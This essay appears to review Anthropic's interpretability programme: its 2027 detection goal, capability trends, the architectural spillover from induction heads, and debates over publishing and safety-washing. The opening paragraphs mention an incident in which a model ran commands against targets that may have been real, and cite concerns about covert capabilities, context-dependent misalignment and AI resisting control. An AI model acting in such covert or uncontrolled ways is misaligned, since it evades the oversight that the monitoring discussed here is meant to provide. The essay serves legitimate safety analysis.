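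An internal monitor might have caught some of these cases sooner. A linear probe needs only one short calculation for each token it checks, so a company could run one continuously. Natural language autoencoders would need far too much computation to run on millions of transcripts. But the first search failed because it left out some transcripts, and no detector could have made up for that omission.

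Interpretability could be more useful for explaining such incidents than for finding them. The instructions said that the targets were simulated, but a transcript may not reveal whether the model believed this. Better test arrangements could prevent the mistake of a model that thinks it is in an exercise, but a model that types the same commands after realising the targets are real has a much more serious problem.

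### The goal for 2027

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic has less than a month left if that means before 2027 begins, or until the end of 2027 on a more generous reading. Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most", so the company has some freedom to decide later whether it has succeeded.

As of December 2026, the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models is clearly unmet, at least if the August Risk Report is a fair guide. In it, Anthropic says its analysis may underestimate models' covert capabilities, as well as how harmful and hard to find some forms of misalignment are when they appear only in certain contexts. A method that met the goal would have removed much of this uncertainty.

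This problem is not unique to Anthropic. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no established way to test whether more capable AI would resist human control or try to take over. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Interpretability might help, but researchers would first have to agree on what counts as finding the problem.

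Capabilities have meanwhile improved quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025, shortly before Amodei set the goal. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would be about 12 times as long by the end of 2027. Anthropic's methods would then have to work on much more capable models than those it is developing them on.

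Progress is slower on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make it less likely that AI will speed up interpretability enough to meet the goal. AI may speed up capabilities research more, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster, while deciding whether an explanation of a model is right takes judgement.

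Anthropic's own progress also seems to have accelerated. According to the summary of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

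In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Amodei called this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, but only model intelligence has a simple measure of progress. A good measure for interpretability would be the share of planted flaws that auditors find with the tools but miss without them. Anthropic could show whether that share was rising by repeating its auditing experiment each year with a few dozen different flaws.

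## Did the research speed up AI or draw effort from other safety work?

Engineers used Anthropic's findings on induction heads to design rivals to the transformer, and some safety researchers asked whether the company should have published them. Others thought interpretability attracted too many people, or that it made a company building powerful AI look more responsible than it was. But the early papers helped create a research field that now extends well beyond Anthropic.

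### Induction heads as a design test

Attention is expensive for long texts because every token can attend to every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A state space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is, but the state has to hold everything the model may need later. In older versions, A, B and C are the same for every token. If the state is a single number and A is 0.9, any input from 20 tokens ago, whether a name or a comma, has faded to 12% of its strength.

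Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, investigated why state space models were worse than transformers at language. They tested the models on two small tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the idea that the skills these tasks require account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, a special token appears once in the middle of a random sequence and again at the end, and the model must recall what followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and must then give the number paired with "a".

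Two existing designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, failed to master either task. Fu and colleagues therefore designed a new layer, H3, to supply the missing skills. One part of it holds the last few tokens, another can remember a token for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs with the current input lets the layer compare tokens. They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better:

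| | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction task, accuracy | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall, accuracy | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Perplexity on web text | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| Perplexity with two attention layers included | – | 19.8 | 19.6 | – |

H3 nearly matched the transformer, which is decent evidence that the tasks measure something language models need. They are an imperfect guide, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tasks but did worse on real text. In the last row, where the models included two ordinary attention layers, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers could do the recall themselves. The lesson from induction heads was therefore most useful to people who wanted to remove attention entirely.

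Two designs from 2023 took the same approach. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) chose test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and cited Anthropic's first two papers. Their 335-million-parameter model matched a transformer while using 20% less training computation. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) wrote that they had built on intuition from two tasks, one of them induction. They let B, C and a step size depend on the current token. A step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, so the model in effect ignores the token, while a large one makes the old state fade and the new token replace it. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast.

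### How much did this add to ordinary scaling?

A 20% saving lets developers do 1.25 times as much with the same computation. At the fourfold yearly growth in computation that Anthropic assumed in 2023, they would gain that much in about two months anyway. A model that matches one twice its size needs roughly half the computation to train on the same text, which equals about six months of growth. These are generous upper limits because they assume that the gains hold for the largest models and are due entirely to induction heads.

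Anthropic's researchers deserve only part of the credit. According to *Zoology* (2023), researchers were building systems for associative recall by 1969 and tested neural networks on a version of the task in 2014. Even without Anthropic, people designing alternatives to attention would probably have noticed that these were weak at recall. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that this old task mattered for large language models.

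In 2023 it was reasonable to think that none of the advances credited to interpretability would last. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online discussion of H3, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan said that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that he knew of none that had contributed to the best models or still helped as models were scaled up. Developers mostly do better by adding computation than by building extra structure into a network, although Chan accepted a few exceptions, such as layer normalisation.

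That reply looks weaker now. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that many recent open models combine attention with other kinds of layers, mostly to save computation on long texts. One of them, Granite-4.0-H, has nine layers of Mamba's successor for every attention layer. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that such hybrids reached a lower loss than pure attention with the same training computation. Its larger model uses ordinary attention in only one layer in eight, so the stored record of earlier tokens, which grows with the text, is about an eighth of the usual size.

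Still, the hybrids keep some attention because the layers that need less compute are bad at recall, and engineers had combined the two before H3. Anthropic did influence the hybrids, but indirectly. Designers also continue to use the tests. *Geometric SSM* (2025) extends the induction task to triggers several tokens long, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses recall of several pairs at once, a task that ordinary attention still solves most easily.

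Interpretability can help designers more directly too. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) analyzes hybrid models and finds that the layers that use less compute build the query that the attention layers use to search the text. One of its stated aims is to learn which layers developers can remove or redesign without breaking recall. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. However, it counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, and much of that has little to do with Anthropic's attempt to reverse engineer whole circuits.

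The early papers probably sped up AI slightly. An effect of a few months on one branch of architecture research is small compared with the hundredfold increase in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which several of Anthropic's founders had worked on.

### Should Anthropic have published?

H3 was one reason Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, wrote *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* in 2023. They argued that researchers should decide case by case, based on how much a result would help alignment compared with capabilities. They suggested showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also noted that most past advances in AI had come from high-level insights and trial and error rather than detailed knowledge of networks.

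Some people wanted far more secrecy. Nate Soares, a long-standing advocate of caution about AI, would have liked a large interpretability community whose members shared research only with each other and promised not to use it to build stronger models. James Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". He believed that exciting research attracts both people who want to improve models and people who want to make them safe, and that the first group is much larger and has an easier task.

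The last step of this argument is not fully convincing, because a paper can help safety more than capabilities even when more people use it for capabilities. A participant in the discussion of H3 pointed out that another way to improve a model may add little when many already exist, while one workable idea for making a model safe could help a great deal when hardly anyone knows how to do it. But this depends on the paper containing something useful for safety, and by 2023 the circuits work had produced more new architectures than safety methods.

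Secrecy would also have held back interpretability tools, which improve when many people use them, report faults and make small changes. One commenter quoted an argument that if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily in five years' time, it would be worth having capabilities six months further ahead by then. Nanda thought that barriers to sharing would be toxic for a young field, and that researchers should worry more about choosing good projects than about what to publish.

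Another contributor thought the risk was low only because interpretability was still poor. In his view, solving alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and anyone who could do that could probably build much better models. This is a good reason to reconsider publishing as the methods improve, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have withheld its 2021 and 2022 papers. Their side effects were modest, and outsiders could check and correct the results only because Anthropic had published them.

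The participants also disagreed about Anthropic's motives. One guessed that its interpretability team was under considerable pressure to produce insights to help the rest of the company build better models. Others thought the team probably chose its own research. Neither side had evidence from inside the company. Studying tiny networks with invented features would have been an odd choice for a team told to improve products, though the company may still have hoped for useful discoveries.

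### Did interpretability take too many people?

The main argument that interpretability drew effort from other safety work comes from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at a 2023 session of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew 3.12 times as many participants as hackathons on other safety topics. He thought many of these people would do more good by attacking models to expose their weaknesses, creating tests for dangerous abilities or doing technical work for regulators.

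These numbers measure what attracted beginners, not what the whole field worked on. A hackathon lasts a few days, and a student who chooses interpretability for a first project may well do something else later. Segerie was less sure that interpretability took too large a share of senior researchers, and noted that Redwood Research and Conjecture had already partly moved away from it.

The replies to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* mostly defended the research without disputing the numbers. Richard Ngo compared it to early work on electricity, whose uses nobody could have described in advance, but agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind saw it as a way to create new tools that other safety methods could build on. Segerie's main complaints were that the research also helps capabilities and that models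 might learn to fool the tools, and Shah replied that these apply to almost any attempt to build aligned AI.

Ryan Greenblatt's view was closer to Segerie's. He thought mechanistic interpretability would be useful only if it achieved very ambitious goals, and estimated that adequately explaining a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200,000 pages. He still somewhat supported Anthropic's approach. If he was right about how much the field had to achieve, having many beginners study small circuits was a poor use of talent, but a few well-equipped teams might still have been worthwhile.

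In a later review of his own article, Segerie wrote that he had been surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, and he largely withdrew his worry that interpretability would boost capabilities. He stood by his point about priorities and was glad that the training programmes had broadened their courses. He still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

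One rough estimate from 2025 put the number of full-time workers in technical AI safety at about 600, up from about 300 in 2022. The estimator used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and said the result was based partly on intuition. The estimate doesn't show how many of the newcomers chose interpretability, but the doubling means interpretability could grow without other safety topics shrinking.

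There is even less public information about Anthropic's own team. Anthropic's research pages list 35 posts on interpretability, about 15% of the posts across its seven research areas. They list 50 on alignment and 38 by the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Post counts are a weak measure of effort, since a post may represent a week's work or a year's, but these counts don't suggest that interpretability crowded out everything else at the company.

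How much effort interpretability drew from other safety work also depends on what its researchers would otherwise have done. Other safety work loses someone who leaves regulation for interpretability, but not a mathematician who would otherwise have made better image classifiers. A university researcher in the publication debate described colleagues like that mathematician, who would publish something regardless and could be drawn into safety by intellectually interesting problems. Segerie himself taught interpretability early in his seminars because it held students' attention better than lessons about risk. The subject probably brought some people into AI safety who would not have come otherwise, though nobody has counted them.

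### Did safety research lend cover to scaling?

Segerie also suspected that some safety research at large AI companies served to legitimise their work on capabilities, though he didn't think this was unique to interpretability. Another critic applied the charge to Anthropic's founders, arguing that they had made models harder to understand by making them so much larger, and then presented interpretability as a solution that could catch up.

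Some evidence suggests that people were too easily reassured. Segerie's later review quoted Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, who said the sparse autoencoder papers were followed by a viral claim that interpretability would soon be solved, and by at least one policy memo that dismissed AI safety advocates on the grounds that it already had been. Anthropic's papers made no such claim and listed their limitations at length. But few policymakers read the limitations section of a paper, and its reputation alone can give false comfort.

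The research also helped Anthropic attract recruits, and the company advertised it when raising money, some of which paid for stronger models. Anthropic had little to cover up in 2021 and 2022, since it kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for internal research. The charge that the research served as cover became more serious once the company released models that were among the most capable available. Critics say some early investors understood Amodei to promise that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment.

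Anthropic defended its approach in a 2023 statement of its views with a broader version of Olah's argument about access. It argued that some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, and that some safety methods may work only in them. The company admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because building such models could also speed up the spread of dangerous technology.

This is a plausible argument for safety research in general, but the first four interpretability papers give it only limited support:

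| Paper | Largest models studied | Did it need Anthropic's large models? |
|---|---|---|
| "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" | Two attention layers | No, although unpublished work on larger models informed it |
| "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" | 13 billion parameters | Partly, but the decisive experiments used small models |
| "Softmax Linear Units" | 50 billion parameters | Yes, to discover that the benefit shrank with size |
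| "Toy Models of Superposition" | Tiny networks | No |

Even the 13-billion-parameter model was only about a thirteenth the size of GPT-3. The experiment that mattered most for large models didn't require Anthropic's models either, since Crosbie and Shutova later ran it on openly available ones. "Softmax Linear Units" is the strongest case for needing Anthropic's resources, because the team had to train its largest model from scratch with a new activation function, which few universities could have afforded.

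Access to frontier models became more useful from 2024, when Anthropic's researchers began to study Claude itself. But interpretability researchers don't have to work for the company that built a model, because the company can give outsiders access. The need for access is a reason for some safety researchers to work with frontier models, but neither that need nor results from toy networks can show whether the world needed another company to build them.

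### The field without Anthropic

By 2025 the research no longer depended on one company. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the field's unsolved questions, has more than two dozen authors, and only three gave Anthropic as their affiliation. The others came from universities such as MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, non-profits such as EleutherAI, and Google DeepMind. Goodfire, a start-up, has offered a product that lets customers steer an open language model through its features.

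Anthropic contributed to this growth with lectures and software that made it easier to start, and with papers that gave newcomers small, well-defined objects to study. For example, Redwood's researchers tested their causal scrubbing method on induction heads. The approach also spread through people such as Nanda, who later joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

Much of this might have happened without Anthropic. Olah's research was well under way before the company existed. The critic who accused the founders of making the problem worse also helped people at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, and noticed a surge of interpretability teams there in 2021. Anthropic didn't publish its first interpretability paper until the last days of that year, so Olah's earlier work had probably attracted most of those teams. At about the same time, academics were also developing ways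 to label the neurons of image networks automatically.

Without Anthropic, Olah would most likely have continued his research elsewhere, perhaps with less computing power and fewer engineers. It is less clear who else would have reverse-engineered transformers in 2021. Amodei knew of no similar effort, and even the researchers who independently arrived at sparse autoencoders started from the idea of superposition, which Anthropic had developed.

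A reasonable guess is that, without Anthropic's early bet, serious reverse engineering of language models would have begun a year or two later, and the delay would have shrunk once ChatGPT made such models famous at the end of 2022. The field might also have been more varied. Many newcomers learned the subject from Anthropic's papers and adopted its interest in circuits and features. With a less dominant example, more of them might have begun with practical problems, as Google DeepMind's team eventually did.
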